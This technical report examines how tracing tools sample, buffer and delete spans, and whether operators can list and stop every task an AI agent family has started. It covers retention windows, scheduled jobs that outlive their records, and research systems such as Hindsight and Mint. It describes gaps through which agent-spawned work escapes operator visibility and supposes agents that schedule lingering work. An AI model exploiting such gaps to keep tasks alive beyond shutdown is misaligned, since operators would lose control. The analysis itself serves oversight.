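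When a collector shuts down normally, the processor makes sampling decisions on the partial traces it has, or drops them if the operator has configured it to. A crash loses both the buffered spans and the stored decisions. If ten collectors together receive 100,000 spans per second and wait 30 seconds before deciding, they hold three million spans, and a crash of one loses about 300,000. Elastic warns that raising the wait and the trace limit will eventually make a collector exceed its memory, and the operating system will then kill it.

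By default, a full buffer evicts the oldest trace when a new one arrives. Long-running families are the most likely to be evicted, because the processor judges age by when the first span arrived, not the latest. Operators can make the processor wait for space instead, but spans then back up in the sending programs' queues, which may overflow. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a new setting divides the processor's work, trace limit and caches among several parallel workers, so the collector decides faster but doesn't hold more traces.

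Two other protective settings mainly affect large families. One, off by default, immediately discards any trace above a set size. The other, a policy that limits the bytes of trace data kept per second, rejects any single trace larger than its burst allowance. OpenTelemetry's example sets that allowance at 5 MB, or about 5,000 spans of 1 KB. A runaway family of 6,000 tasks would exceed it, even on an otherwise idle system.

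The processor counts the traces it evicts early and those it drops for their size, and it measures how late spans arrive. An operator can learn that the collector lost 40 traces this morning, but not which ones, because the counters don't contain trace identifiers. Meyer and Cai describe the same problem for developers. When a test trace fails to appear, the cause may be faulty instrumentation, a wrong setting or a policy that worked as intended. The collector can label each kept trace with the policy that selected it, but it can't do this for discarded traces.

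Since version 0.148, people who build their own collector can attach code that runs whenever the processor decides not to keep a trace. The code receives the trace identifier and the buffered data, so it could save the parent identifiers before the spans are discarded. It would not run for spans lost in a crash.

### How complete the collector's view is

A tail sampler can only evaluate the spans that reach it. Elastic describes the processor as buffering 100% of incoming traces, but that excludes spans of running tasks, which haven't arrived yet, and spans that a head-based sampler rejected, which never will. For this reason, OpenTelemetry tells users to record everything in the libraries first.

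Very busy systems often don't send every trace to the tail-based sampler. OpenTelemetry describes a common arrangement in which a head-based sampler first reduces the volume, to protect the collectors from overload, and a tail-based sampler chooses from what is left. A policy that keeps "all errors" then keeps only the errors in the first sample, which is a tenth of them at a head rate of 10%.

For a quiet family, the head and tail sampling rates may multiply. At rates of 10% and 5%, the family has a 0.5% chance of surviving if the two choices are independent. The choices are generally independent when the processor uses its older method of hashing the trace ID. An alpha feature makes the processor reuse the head-based sampler's random value, which raises the overall rate to 5%. Overload can lower it again, since a tail-based sampler that can't keep up may have to fall back on simpler techniques,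 according to OpenTelemetry.

The collector has, at best, every exported span that arrived during the wait. This is far more than a head-based sampler has when it decides, so tail sampling is much better at finding failures. But the processor uses these spans to decide which traces to discard, and the operator sees only the traces that the policies keep.

### Keeping every agent trace

An operator can argue that the fault lies in the sampling policies and add one that keeps all agent traces. This answers the objection if the new policy applies to every span and every sampling decision.

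The sampling rule has to match each piece of the trace by itself. A policy that looks for an "invoke_agent" span fails in the six-hour example, because A1's span arrives four minutes before A's. Labeling every span from every process in the family is safer. Meyer and Cai use a similar method for debugging, in which an environment variable attaches a "force_sample" attribute to everything a program emits. If all sixteen tasks carry the label, a late span gets the same sampling decision whether it inherits an earlier one or triggers a new one. Spans from a tool or outside service that doesn't set the label can still be lost if they arrive alone.

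The drop policies need checking too, because they override every keep policy. In one of Meyer and Cai's tests, a trace that should always have been kept was dropped because it was also a health check. Their rule matches successful requests to addresses ending in "/health", "/metrics" and the like. An agent checking whether a server it has just started is running would make such a request, and one matching span appears to be enough to discard everything the collector holds for that trace at that moment.

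The libraries also have to record every agent task, the collectors need enough memory to avoid evicting traces, and there can be no size or rate cap. Even then, a crash can destroy spans in the buffer. Testing spans on arrival reduces this risk, because the processor exports a labelled trace immediately instead of holding it for 30 seconds. The operator could also route labelled spans around the processor, since all of them are kept anyway.

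Many agent systems could afford to keep every trace. *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, from the open-source AI platform MLflow, advises against sampling traces of language model and agent calls. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling at tens of small traces per second or fewer, or where regulation forbids dropping data and there is no cheap storage for the unsampled part. With a working keep-all policy, the backend receives a span for every agent task that has ended, unless the span is lost in transit. Tasks that are still running do not appear, and the backend keeps the spans it receives only for its retention window.

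## Retention windows and tasks that outlive them

If the operator keeps every agent trace and all sixteen spans reach the backend, the backend will still delete them after a fixed number of days, even if the family has left something behind that can still run.

### How long tracing tools keep data

Commercial tracing services mostly keep traces for eight to 30 days by default. Splunk's default is eight days, and customers who want 15 or 30 have to ask the company. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists 15 or 30 days for stored spans, depending on the plan. AWS and Google Cloud keep traces for 30 days, and customers cannot change this. According to *Configure data storage and retention for Distributed Tracing*, Dynatrace keeps spans for ten days by default, but customers can create storage areas that hold them for up to ten years.

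Operators who run their own backend choose the retention window. Grafana's *Configure Tempo* gives a default of 336 hours (14 days), which the operator can change for the whole system or for one team that shares it. Jaeger relies on a separate database, so the window depends on that database and its settings. Jaeger's *Storage Backends* gives two weeks as an example for the main store. With Cassandra, traces last only two days by default, according to Netcracker, which publishes its own packaging of Jaeger.

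LangSmith, LangChain's tool for tracing AI agents, has a 14-day retention tier and a longer, more expensive one. From September 14, 2026, the longer tier is capped at 180 days for new traces on the hosted service, according to LangChain's *Manage billing in your account*. Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing agents, deletes nothing unless the operator sets a limit, according to its *Data Retention* page, though its hosted version restricts how far back customers can look.

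| Tool | Default window | Longest window offered | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog, request traces | 15 or 30 days, by plan | 30 days; life of the account for viewed traces | July 2026 |
| Dynatrace | 10 days | 10 years | June 2026 |
| Splunk | 8 days | 30 days; 13 months for viewed traces | September 2026 |
| Grafana Tempo | 14 days | Set by the operator | May 2026 |
| AWS X-Ray | 30 days | 30 days | July 2026 |
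| Google Cloud Trace | 30 days | 30 days | September 2026 |
| Jaeger | Depends on the database | No limit, for traces saved by hand | July 2026 |
| LangChain, LangSmith | 14 days | 180 days | October 2026 |
| Langfuse | No automatic deletion | Unlimited if self-hosted; 30 days to 3 years of access if hosted | September 2026 |
| Datadog, agent traces | 15 days | 90 days | July 2026 |

Windows have been shorter still. Lightstep's *Understand data retention in Cloud Observability*, last updated in September 2023, gives a default of three days.

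Vendors keep some other records for much longer. Datadog stores the pipelines, stages and jobs of software builds for 15 months, and these form families of tasks much as agents do. The 15-day limit for agent traces probably reflects price and debugging habits more than any technical limit. According to Netcracker, Jaeger on Cassandra also keeps one kind of lineage forever by default, the map of which services call which. An operator could learn from that map that the agent service calls the job service, but not that C started C4.

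LangChain's *Data retention* gives two good reasons to delete traces, cost and privacy. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organizations to delete personal data they no longer need. Traces of AI agents often contain prompts and outputs, so the privacy argument is strong for them, but it is weaker for a bare record that one task started another. LangChain deletes the inputs and outputs when a trace expires but may keep some metadata indefinitely for analytics and billing.

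### Where the clock starts

With a 30-day retention window, a long task's record can be deleted less than 30 days after the task ends. Langfuse deletes records every night, based on when each operation started. If a root task starts on day 0 and runs for 20 days, and its last job starts on day 20, Langfuse would delete the root's record around day 30 and the job's around day 50. In between, the job's record points to a parent that is no longer in the store. A task that runs for 31 days is already past the limit when it ends, so a record that arrives then would last only until the next nightly deletion.

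According to Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits*, the older Cloud Trace interface accepts spans with timestamps up to 14 days in the past. Google does not specify whether the limit applies to a span's start or end time. If it applies to the start, a task that ran for 15 days could not be recorded as a normal span. The limit is not listed for the newer interface that OpenTelemetry's libraries use.

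A late span can also be hard to find even when it is stored. Tempo records the period each storage block covers so that searches can skip blocks outside the requested time range. By default, only spans within two minutes of the expected range can extend that period, and Grafana warns that searches may miss traces outside this margin. An operator who searches the hour when a six-hour task began could therefore miss its span, which arrived much later. An operator who has the trace identifier can avoid the problem by looking it up without a time range.

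### Spans that arrive but are not stored

Several products receive all the spans customers send and then store only some of them for searching. Datadog calls these steps ingestion and indexing. A customer can set every library to record everything, see the full volume on the ingestion charts and still find only a fraction of the traces a day later.

Datadog's *Trace Retention* describes the filters that choose what to index. One filter is always on and combines two samples. The first is a flat 1% of traces. The second, a "diversity" sample, covers the spans where a request enters a service. At most every 15 minutes, it takes at least one example, with its trace, for each combination of service, operation and a few other properties. It also takes slow requests and a selection of errors, and it keeps its traces for 30 days. Customers can add filters that keep matching spans for 15 days.

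Under these rules, an agent that runs twice a day will normally be the only example of its kind in its 15-minute window, so its trace is kept. If a runaway agent starts 1,000 identical jobs in 15 minutes, each in its own trace, the flat sample keeps about ten and the diversity sample adds a few more. The rest are lost unless they fail or a custom filter catches them.

The order of custom filters also matters, because Datadog applies only the first one that matches a span. Suppose an operator adds a filter that keeps 10% of spans from the agent service to save money, and later adds a second filter below it that keeps every span in which an agent starts a job. The first filter still drops 90% of those job-start spans, because the second never applies to them.

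Datadog's design has one advantage for a shutdown. If the filters keep any span of the family, an operator who opens it sees the whole trace, including spans that the filters rejected. But a search covers only indexed spans, so a query for all jobs started by C might return two of the four, with no sign that any are missing. Customers can pay to index whole traces. In Datadog's example, with a span rate of 50% and a trace rate of 10%, half of the traces that contain a matching span have their matching spans indexed, and a tenth of that half, or 5%, are indexed in full.

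AWS now offers an option that loses much less. According to AWS's *Transaction Search*, customers can store all their spans as logs and index only a percentage of them as trace summaries. The index covers 1% by default, according to AWS's *Enable transaction search*, but operators can still search all the attributes of the other 99% in the logs. Logs also have their own retention setting, so these spans aren't bound by X-Ray's 30-day limit. Of the designs that sort spans after receiving them, this one suits lineage best, because sampling makes some spans less convenient to use but doesn't discard them.

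Dynatrace lets customers sort spans by rule into storage areas with different windows, or discard matching spans. A team might reasonably keep agents' spans for a year and leave their jobs' spans in the default area. After ten days, the operator would see the root and subagents A, B and C, with no sign that twelve jobs had run. Sentry extends span retention for its larger customers, but only as what its *Data Retention Periods* calls "sampled retention". LangSmith rejects further operations once a trace holds 25,000, according to LangChain, a limit that would affect only very large families.

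### Traces that last because someone opened them

According to *Configure extended trace retention*, Splunk keeps a trace longer if someone opens it in Splunk's interface within 7 days and 20 hours, four hours before the default window closes. The trace then lasts 30 days, or up to 13 months if an administrator has chosen that. The feature is on by default. Datadog keeps viewed traces for as long as the customer's account exists. Jaeger can keep traces forever in a separate archive, but only those that a user has saved by hand.

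This works well for debugging, because an engineer who has linked a trace in a bug report will want it to be there next month. It works less well for a shutdown, which often begins with a suspicion that nobody had when the traces were recorded. Suppose subagents B and C each run in their own trace on a system with Splunk's defaults. An engineer opens B's trace on day 2 because B was slow. C was fast and reported success, so nobody opens its trace, and Splunk deletes it on day 8. On day 20, an investigator finds B's trace but nothing about C, which may be the subagent that scheduled more work. If the incident comes to light months later, B's trace is gone too, unless someone lengthened the extension.

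LangChain's support article *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention* describes an earlier rule under which any feedback on a trace, or adding it to a review queue, extended its retention from 14 days to 400. Feedback and notes given in the interface no longer extend retention, but automated evaluators and rules still do unless the customer opts out. One match extends the whole trace, and a rule that works on threads (groups of related traces) extends every trace in the thread. This is close to what a lineage record needs, because a match on one suspicious task can preserve the traces of related tasks. But these rules stop working once the customer reaches its monthly limit on extended traces, and a single runaway family of tasks could use up that limit.

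### A job that runs every thirty days

For example, an agent might prepare a requested report and schedule a job to refresh it every 30 days. The backend has a 15-day retention window and records everything, without sampling or loss.

| Day | What happens | What the backend can show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent handles the request and schedules the job | The request, the agent and the scheduling |
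| 15 | The window closes on those records | Nothing |
| 30 | The job runs for the first time | One run with no ancestor |
| 45 | The window closes on the first run | Nothing |
| 60 | The job runs again | One run with no ancestor |

From day 15, the backend no longer links the request to the job, although the job could continue for years. For half of that time, the backend has no record of the job at all. An operator who decides on day 20 to stop everything the request started will find no descendants. On day 31, the operator can see a recent run, but it looks like the start of a new lineage.

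A developer could copy the request's trace identifier into the scheduled job, so that each run links back to the request. On day 30 the operator would then know that an ancestor existed, but its trace would already be deleted. Langfuse describes the same effect in its own product, where a dataset entry can refer to a trace that the retention rule has deleted.

The scheduler still lists the job, and an operator could stop it there, but the scheduler may not record which request the job came from. Without that link, the operator has to examine every scheduled job or cancel them all, including the legitimate ones.

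A 30-day retention window can still be too short for a monthly job. If a request on January 1 schedules a job for the first of each month, the first run comes 31 days later, one day after X-Ray or Google Cloud Trace would have dropped the request's trace.

The general condition is simple to write down. Let s be the time at which the backend stores the record that X started Y, and let W be the retention window. Let e be the last moment at which Y, or anything that Y goes on to start, could still run. The record lasts for as long as the operator may need it only if:

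W ≥ e − s

A retention window fixed in days is too short whenever a descendant task can stay alive or dormant for longer than the window. No fixed window is long enough for a recurring job without an end date, so its lineage record would have to last as long as the tasks do.

Capping the life of each task does not solve this, because e depends on the whole line of descent. Suppose no task may run for more than ten days, and each one starts a successor, in a new trace, just before it stops. The first task runs from day 0 to day 10, the second to day 20, the third to day 30 and the fourth to day 40. With a 15-day window, the only link that survives on day 36 is the one between the third and fourth tasks. An operator who starts from the original request finds nothing, although no task has exceeded ten days. A cap on the lifetime of the whole family, counted from the root, would help.

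### Legal minimum periods

Audit and security rules often set a minimum retention period, whereas debugging tools set a maximum. The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that automatically log events throughout the system's lifetime (Article 12). Providers (Article 19) and organizations that use the systems (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

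Article 12 asks for logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result. A regulator could argue that an agent starting other agents is an event relevant to risk, but the Act does not mention it, and many agent systems will not count as high-risk.

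In August 2021, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set a longer minimum for US federal agencies. Its memorandum M-21-31 told them to keep most categories of log, including those from operating systems, network devices, identity systems and cloud services, for 12 months in active storage and a further 18 months in cold storage. Each entry should contain items such as a timestamp, a device identifier and, where appropriate, the user and the command executed. Where possible, each event should also have a unique identifier so that analysts can correlate events. These details would be useful for building a lineage record, but agencies do not have to record which event caused which.

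The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires 12 months of audit logs, with the latest three months immediately available. Companies that handle card data must log events including access to that data, administrators' actions, failed logins and the creation or deletion of system-level objects. A new scheduled job might count as a system-level object, depending on how the company reads the term. Each entry must give the event's origin, which could be a machine or an account rather than the task that caused the event.

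None of the three rules requires complete parent-child records, so a company could satisfy all of them and still be unable to list an agent's descendants. But under these rules, most tracing backends could not be the only place a company keeps the covered logs. Google Cloud Trace keeps traces for 30 days, far short of six months, and even LangSmith's 180-day maximum is at least a day short. Operators can export the data instead. Langfuse, for example, can copy traces on a schedule to cloud storage, where the operator sets the retention period.

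Longer retention periods make the 30-day job much easier to trace. A federal agency that logged the scheduling would still have the record in cold storage two years later. But these minimums also count from the date of the event, so a job scheduled far enough ahead can still outlast its record. A company that deletes its card-system logs after exactly 12 months could lose the scheduling record for an annual job at about the time the job first runs.

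## Experiments and production studies of trace capture

A tracing tool's documentation gives its defaults, but not how many complete traces survive in a busy system. To measure that, some researchers send a known number of requests to a test application and count the complete traces, which shows how much went missing. Others analyze traces that a large company has already collected. This data reflects real software and load, but it does not include requests that left no record.

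### Complete traces under load

For their 2022 preprint, Zhang and colleagues built an artificial application of 93 services, modeled on traces that Alibaba had published, and ran it on a private cluster with 544 processor cores. They raised the load to as much as 14,000 requests per second and marked a random 1% of requests as faulty when those requests finished. They then counted how many marked requests had a complete trace, meaning one with records from every machine involved.

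| Method | Marked requests with a complete trace | Loss of peak throughput | Peak traffic to the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-based sampling at 1% | About 1% at all loads | Negligible | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail-based sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Tail-based sampling, services wait for the collector | About 78% at 6,000 requests per second | 42% | 72 MB/s |
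| Hindsight | 99–100% at all loads | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

Tail-based sampling did badly because the collector could not keep up. The services' queues filled, and the libraries dropped spans from many different traces. At peak load, 98.8% of the traces the collector captured were incomplete. The variant in the third row avoided some of this loss by making each service wait until the collector had accepted its spans, which slowed the application.

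The tail-based result is relevant to anyone who plans to record every agent trace. The libraries in this test recorded every request and the marking was random, so 71% also estimates the share of *all* requests whose spans arrived complete at 2,000 requests per second. A keep-all policy relies on the same libraries and the same kind of collector to receive spans. More or faster collectors would raise the load at which losses start, and the software has changed since 2022. Most agent systems start far fewer than 2,000 tasks per second, but a runaway family of tasks could reach that load, so an operator who relies on full recording should know where losses start in their own system.

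### Traces that stay on the machine

Hindsight, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, records trace data for every request but sends a trace to the backend only when a service detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response. Zhang and colleagues call this retroactive sampling. Each service writes its trace data to a block of shared memory on its own machine, 1 GB by default. Writing a 32-byte event takes about eight nanoseconds. A background program indexes which parts of the memory belong to which trace. A service that detects a symptom fires a trigger with the trace identifier. A central coordinator then contacts the other machines that handled the request, and each sends its part of the trace to the backend.

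The coordinator finds those machines through breadcrumbs, which are machine addresses that travel with the request. When the root calls subagent A on another machine, the call carries the address of the root's machine, and the recorder on A's machine stores it. The caller can also store the address of the machine it is about to call. Following these addresses from one machine to the next took less than 13 milliseconds at ordinary trigger rates and less than 100 milliseconds when a deliberately faulty trigger fired for half of all requests.

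Breadcrumbs are the part of Hindsight most relevant to a shutdown, because the recorder gets them when a request arrives, before the task ends. Suppose the operator wants to stop the sixteen tasks while C and its jobs are still running. If the root and C had stored the addresses of the machines they called as breadcrumbs, the coordinator could find every machine that had received part of the work. An address doesn't identify a task, however, so the operator would still have to find the jobs on each machine. The trace data arrives later. A service hands a 32 kB buffer to the recorder only when it is full or the request's work on that thread has ended, so a task that writes little trace data can run for hours before the recorder has any of it.

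Hindsight also protects data that ordinary libraries lose when a program crashes. The trace data the program has already written remains in shared memory, and the recorder can still send it. A kernel crash or hardware failure destroys this data. If the recorder crashes, the coordinator can no longer follow breadcrumbs through that machine, so Zhang and colleagues suggest carrying the addresses of the last several machines instead of only one.

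By default, when the shared memory reaches 80% of capacity, the recorder starts to evict the least recently active traces, except those for which a trigger has already fired. Zhang and colleagues call the time between writing data and overwriting it the event horizon, and they measured its effect by delaying the triggers. With a 100 MB pool, Hindsight captured over 90% of the triggered traces in full when triggers came three seconds late, but under 20% when they came 6.4 seconds late. With a 10 MB pool, a delay of 0.6 seconds was enough to bring the figure below 20%. Zhang and colleagues estimated the horizon of the default 1 GB pool at around a minute, though it was 5.2 seconds in one test that generated 330 MB of trace data per second.

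A trace becomes incomplete as soon as one machine overwrites its part, and a trigger can't recover the lost data. The breadcrumbs are lost too, because the recorder keeps them in the same index entry, so the coordinator may lose its route to other machines.

A one-minute horizon is enough for errors, which usually show up within seconds, but a shutdown may begin hours or days after the relevant task was created. In the six-hour family, subagent A and its jobs finish within about five minutes. If A ran on a busy machine that did no other work for the family, an operator who fired a trigger in the third hour would find none of the family's trace data there.

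Most agent systems produce little trace data, so their horizon could be much longer. Each buffer holds data from only one trace, so 80% of a 1 GB pool has room for about 25,000 small traces. On a machine that starts one small trace per second, the data would last about seven hours. That might be long enough for a shutdown on the same day, but not for a job that an agent scheduled last month.

An operator who became suspicious of a running agent family could also fire a trigger by hand and receive most of what the family did from then on. The recorder cannot evict a triggered trace in the normal way, and the trigger travels with the request, so machines that join later report their data too. Firing a trigger at the start of every family would amount to full recording, plus breadcrumbs. The main exception is overload, when recorders drop some triggered traces. They choose these by a hash of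 the trace identifier, so all machines tend to drop the same ones.

### Fault capture and whole-tree capture

Hindsight's 99–100% score measures fault capture, the share of faulty or unusual requests for which the system saves a trace. A shutdown depends instead on whole-tree capture, the share of all request trees that the system records in full. In the same test, only the marked 1% of requests fired a trigger, so Hindsight's whole-tree capture was about 1%, no better than head-based sampling's.

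If a share f of requests is faulty, and a sampler keeps a share a of the faulty traces and a share b of the normal ones, then:

whole-tree capture ≤ f × a + (1 − f) × b

The two sides are equal only if every kept trace is complete. When faults are rare, the share of normal traces kept (b) matters far more than the share of abnormal traces kept (a). *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares three research samplers, Perch, Sifter and TraceMesh, which each keep more than 80% of abnormal traces and less than 1% of normal ones. About 4% of traces in the paper's own test data involved a fault, so with that data such a sampler would keep at most about 5% of all traces. Traces from an agent family whose tasks all succeed would be among the normal ones.

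Capturing faults is a reasonable goal for debugging, but engineers also need other traces. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 27.17% of trace queries by Alibaba's analysts over 30 days in February and March 2024 were for traces that sampling had discarded. The company was combining head-based and tail-based sampling at the time. In one case, analysts needed particular requests from four days earlier, and nobody could have predicted which ones.

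The 27% figure is a share of queries, so it does not show what share of requests had no trace. Analysts probably look up slow and failed requests most often, and tail-based sampling is designed to keep those. If so, more than 27% of all requests had no trace.

### Keeping something from every request

Huang and colleagues built Mint, which keeps an outline of every request and full details of only some. Wu and colleagues built Autoscope, which keeps a few whole spans from every trace. Both are much more useful for a shutdown than a sampler that discards whole traces, because they keep some record of every task family after its tasks have finished.

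Mint starts on the machine where the work happens, splitting each span into a pattern, the part that recurs, and the values that vary. For a database query, the pattern is the query text with the specific values blanked out. Mint then uses parent identifiers to join the spans that belong to one trace on that machine, and stores the shape of this fragment as a list of parent-child relations between patterns. It needs to store each distinct shape only once. To record which traces had that shape, Mint adds their identifiers to a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits that can show whether an identifier is definitely absent from a set or probably present.

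The filter is what makes the outline so small. For a false-positive rate p, a Bloom filter needs this much space per identifier:

bits per identifier = −ln p ÷ (ln 2)²

At Mint's default false-positive rate of 1%, a Bloom filter uses 9.6 bits per trace identifier, compared with 128 bits for the full identifier. One of Mint's 4 KB filters can therefore cover about 3,400 traces.

On two open-source test applications, Mint used an average of 2.7% of the storage and 4.2% of the network traffic that full recording required. These figures include the full details of the 5% of requests that the researchers had marked as abnormal. In a production system at Alibaba, with sampling set to 10%, Mint increased outgoing network traffic by 2.88%, compared with 19.35% for OpenTelemetry with head-based sampling. Mint increased response times by 0.21%. Over 14 days, it returned at least an outline of every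 trace that users of three Alibaba systems looked up.

These savings depend on many traces having the same shape. In one hour, five Alibaba services each produced between 79,000 and 147,000 traces, but only three to eight distinct shapes. Traces from AI agents probably vary more, because a model decides at run time which tools to call and how many subagents to start. If most families had a unique shape, Mint would have to store a separate shape for most of them and would save less.

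Mint's outline keeps parent-child links, but they connect kinds of operation rather than individual operations. If the sixteen tasks ran on one machine and Mint did not select their trace for full storage, the outline would show a root that started three subagents, each of which started four jobs, provided the encoding repeats an entry for each identical job. Mint would not send the jobs' names, process numbers and identifiers to the backend, because they are variable values. The operator could check a list of tasks against the count, much as with the child counts that Ertl proposes, but would not have the list itself.

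Mint's outline can also lose information about lineage when work crosses machines or traces. Mint joins fragments from different machines by matching the operation that ends one with the operation that begins the next. If subagents A, B and C run the same code on three machines, the outline may not show which group of jobs belongs to which subagent. This is a problem for someone who wants to stop only C, though hardly for someone stopping the whole family. If a queued job starts its own trace with a link back to the old one, the outline would probably lose the connection, because the linked identifier is another variable value.

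Mint's errors are mostly harmless for a shutdown, because a Bloom filter can wrongly indicate that a trace had a certain shape but can't miss one that did. False matches can add up, though. Huang and colleagues report that filters fill up and are sent every 1.2 seconds on average, or 72,000 a day. At a 1% error rate, a search through all of them would give about 720 false matches, which the backend has to rule out by checking whether the fragments fit together. The guarantee against omissions covers only data that has reached the backend. A machine that fails can lose its latest filter and any new shapes from the past minute.

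Autoscope uses the application's source code to choose which spans of a trace to keep. It finds functions that always run together, meaning that every path through the program that calls one also calls the other, so a span from either is evidence that both ran. Autoscope groups these spans, keeps at least one from each group, and fills any remaining allowance with spans that took unusually long. It then uses the code to rebuild the rest of the trace.

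Wu and colleagues tested Autoscope on about 45,700 traces from two open-source applications, a train-ticket service and a social network. It kept 14.7% of the spans in one and 24.9% in the other, an average reduction of 80.2%, slightly less than the 81.2% reported in the paper's abstract. It kept 98.1% of the faulty spans. With the same sampling budget, TraceMesh, the best of the three whole-trace samplers tested, kept 92.3%, and random selection kept 20%.

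In this design, the parent-child links come mostly from the code. When Wu and colleagues removed the code analysis and kept only the selected spans, the spans no longer formed a usable tree, and automatic diagnosis ranked the true cause first in 27.4% of cases, worse than with any of the whole-trace samplers.

This is a poor fit for agents because the source code shows that an agent can start jobs, but the number depends on the model's output. If C starts jobs in a loop, the code is the same for four jobs as for 400, so it can't show how many spans Autoscope dropped. Code analysis also has trouble with network calls, functions chosen at run time, and work spread over several threads. Wu and colleagues fill some of these gaps with traces from generated test traffic, but those traces would not include a script that an agent wrote an hour ago.

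| Design | What it keeps from every request | Parent-child links | What a shutdown would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | All trace data, in local memory for about a minute by default | Exact | Anything overwritten before a trigger |
| Mint | The shape of the trace, in the backend | Stored, between kinds of operation | Identifiers of individual tasks |
| Autoscope | At least one span from each group that always runs together | Mostly inferred from source code | Dropped tasks' identifiers and, in loops, probably their number |

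All three were designed and tested for diagnosis. None of the experiments measured whether an operator could list every task that a request had started. Hindsight's test comes closest because it counts a trace only if every machine's part arrived, but it applies that standard only to requests with a fault.

### Broken paths at Meta and Alibaba

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) analyzes 6.5 million traces that Meta collected on December 21, 2022. Meta's applications consist of thousands of small services that call one another. Its tracing system, Canopy, keeps traces for 30 days. The study covers three of Canopy's sampling profiles, which are sets of rules that teams attach to particular services. Together, these profiles supplied 0.5% of that day's traces. One profile records 0.01% of requests to a group of advertising functions, up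 to 65 traces per second.

Canopy's traces are incomplete by design. A profile can start recording at a service in the middle of a request, and another can stop recording further down. One of the three profiles covers the ranking of items such as posts in a feed. Its traces always begin partway through a request, because other services call the ranking service. These traces record what the ranking service started but not what started it.

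Huye and colleagues found that many recorded call paths ended too early because of rate limits, dropped records and services without tracing code. They could reconstruct a few of these paths because they knew that the calls ended at databases, but most were unrecoverable. Deeper paths were more likely to be cut short, so in a shutdown, the tasks furthest from the original request are the least likely to be on record.

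When a called service leaves no record, Canopy can insert a placeholder for it, sometimes with the service's name, because the calling service records the messages it sends. In the agent example, if C4's record were missing, C's record would still show that C had sent a request. The placeholder couldn't show what C4 started, but a plain tree of spans would have no sign of C4 at all.

Even a complete path may end at a service name too general to identify the task. Meta's scheduler for machine-learning training jobs, for example, appears in the data as a single service with more than 270,000 running copies. A trace that reached it would show a request for a training job, but the service name would not identify the job.

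The traces were mostly wide and shallow. In the profile for the notifications tab, the median trace had 498 service calls and was four levels deep. The largest trace in the study had 253,877 calls. If each record had an independent 0.1% chance of being lost, about 61% of traces with 498 calls would be complete.

Meta also logs which services it deploys and which ones communicate. This dataset covers every deployed service, goes back 22 months and takes up 17 MB, while 30 days of sampled traces take up 13.1 petabytes. The researchers used it to count 18,500 active services without relying on traces. They point out that an earlier study of another company counted services from sampled traces and so may have missed some. A long record of lineage between services takes little storage, but like the service map that Jaeger can store, it contains no individual requests.

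Alibaba has published traces that can be checked call by call. Its 2021 dataset covers 12 hours and 20 million traces, and its 2022 dataset covers 13 days and an estimated 13 billion traces. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024) examined all of the first dataset and 12 hours of the second in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*.

Alibaba's tracing system gives each call a path number as well as a trace identifier. If the root is numbered 0, subagents A, B and C would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and A's first job would be 0.1.1. A two-way call should leave two records, one from the caller and one from the called service. The table shows the share of traces with at least one case of each problem.

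| Problem | 2021 | 2022 | Effect on lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a call's two records is missing | 99.48% | 85.77% | None, because the other record has the link |
| All records are missing for a call in the middle of a path | 35.23% | 11.42% | The tree breaks, but the gap is visible |
| Too many records share one path number | 30.16% | 6.86% | Several calls can look like one |
| Records disagree about the caller | 33% | 7.94% | A task may appear under the wrong parent |
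| Records disagree about the called service | 26.84% | 2.56% | It is unclear which service did the work |
| A name is missing | 94.2% | 67.05% | Caller or called service is unknown, unless another record names it |

The paper's text gives somewhat higher figures for two of the 2021 rows, 42.18% for shared path numbers and 37% for disagreement about the caller, so those rates are approximate. The most striking figure, 99.48%, matters least here because one surviving record is enough to place a call in the tree. Breaks in the middle of a path matter much more, and they affected about a third of the traces in 2021 and a ninth in 2022.

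In their Alibaba study, Huye and colleagues attribute these problems to data loss, in which the tracing system drops records or parts of them, and to faulty context propagation, in which a service fails to give each call its own path number. If A started all four of its jobs as 0.1.1, for example, software that follows Alibaba's specification would build a tree with one job under A. Anything the four jobs started would appear under the same number, so an operator could not tell which job had started what. Recording every trace would not fix this error, because sampling doesn't cause it.

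Path numbers preserve more of a call's ancestry than OpenTelemetry's parent identifiers, which point back only one step. If only A1's record survives, we can still infer from its number, 0.1.1, that there was a call 0.1 and a root above it. The researchers wrote Casper, a program that uses this redundancy to repair broken traces. When they discarded traces with inconsistencies instead, 58.32% of traces in the 2021 data were fully connected. Casper raised this to 83.82%, and in the 2022 data from 86.42% to 98.6%.

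A fully connected trace can still be incomplete. Huye and colleagues note that records missing before a trace's first path number or after its last can't be detected. If both records of C4's call are missing, the other fifteen tasks still form a single tree, so the trace counts as fully connected. If services number their calls in order, losing C3 would leave a gap between 0.3.2 and 0.3.4, but losing C4 would leave no gap. The true share of complete traces in the 2022 data could therefore be well below 98.6%, but the size of the difference can't be determined from the dataset.

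More recent production data is limited. *Complexity at Scale* (2025), an analysis of an Alibaba system, describes quantitative studies of real microservice systems as relatively few and narrow. It notes that earlier work on Alibaba used 12 hours of traces in two cases and 14 days in another. *Distributed Traces of Microservices Architecture* (2024), a list of public datasets, names Meta, Alibaba and Uber among the sources of real traces. Huang and colleagues' query figures from early 2024 are newer than the Meta and Alibaba traces, but they measure which lookups failed, not which tasks went unrecorded.

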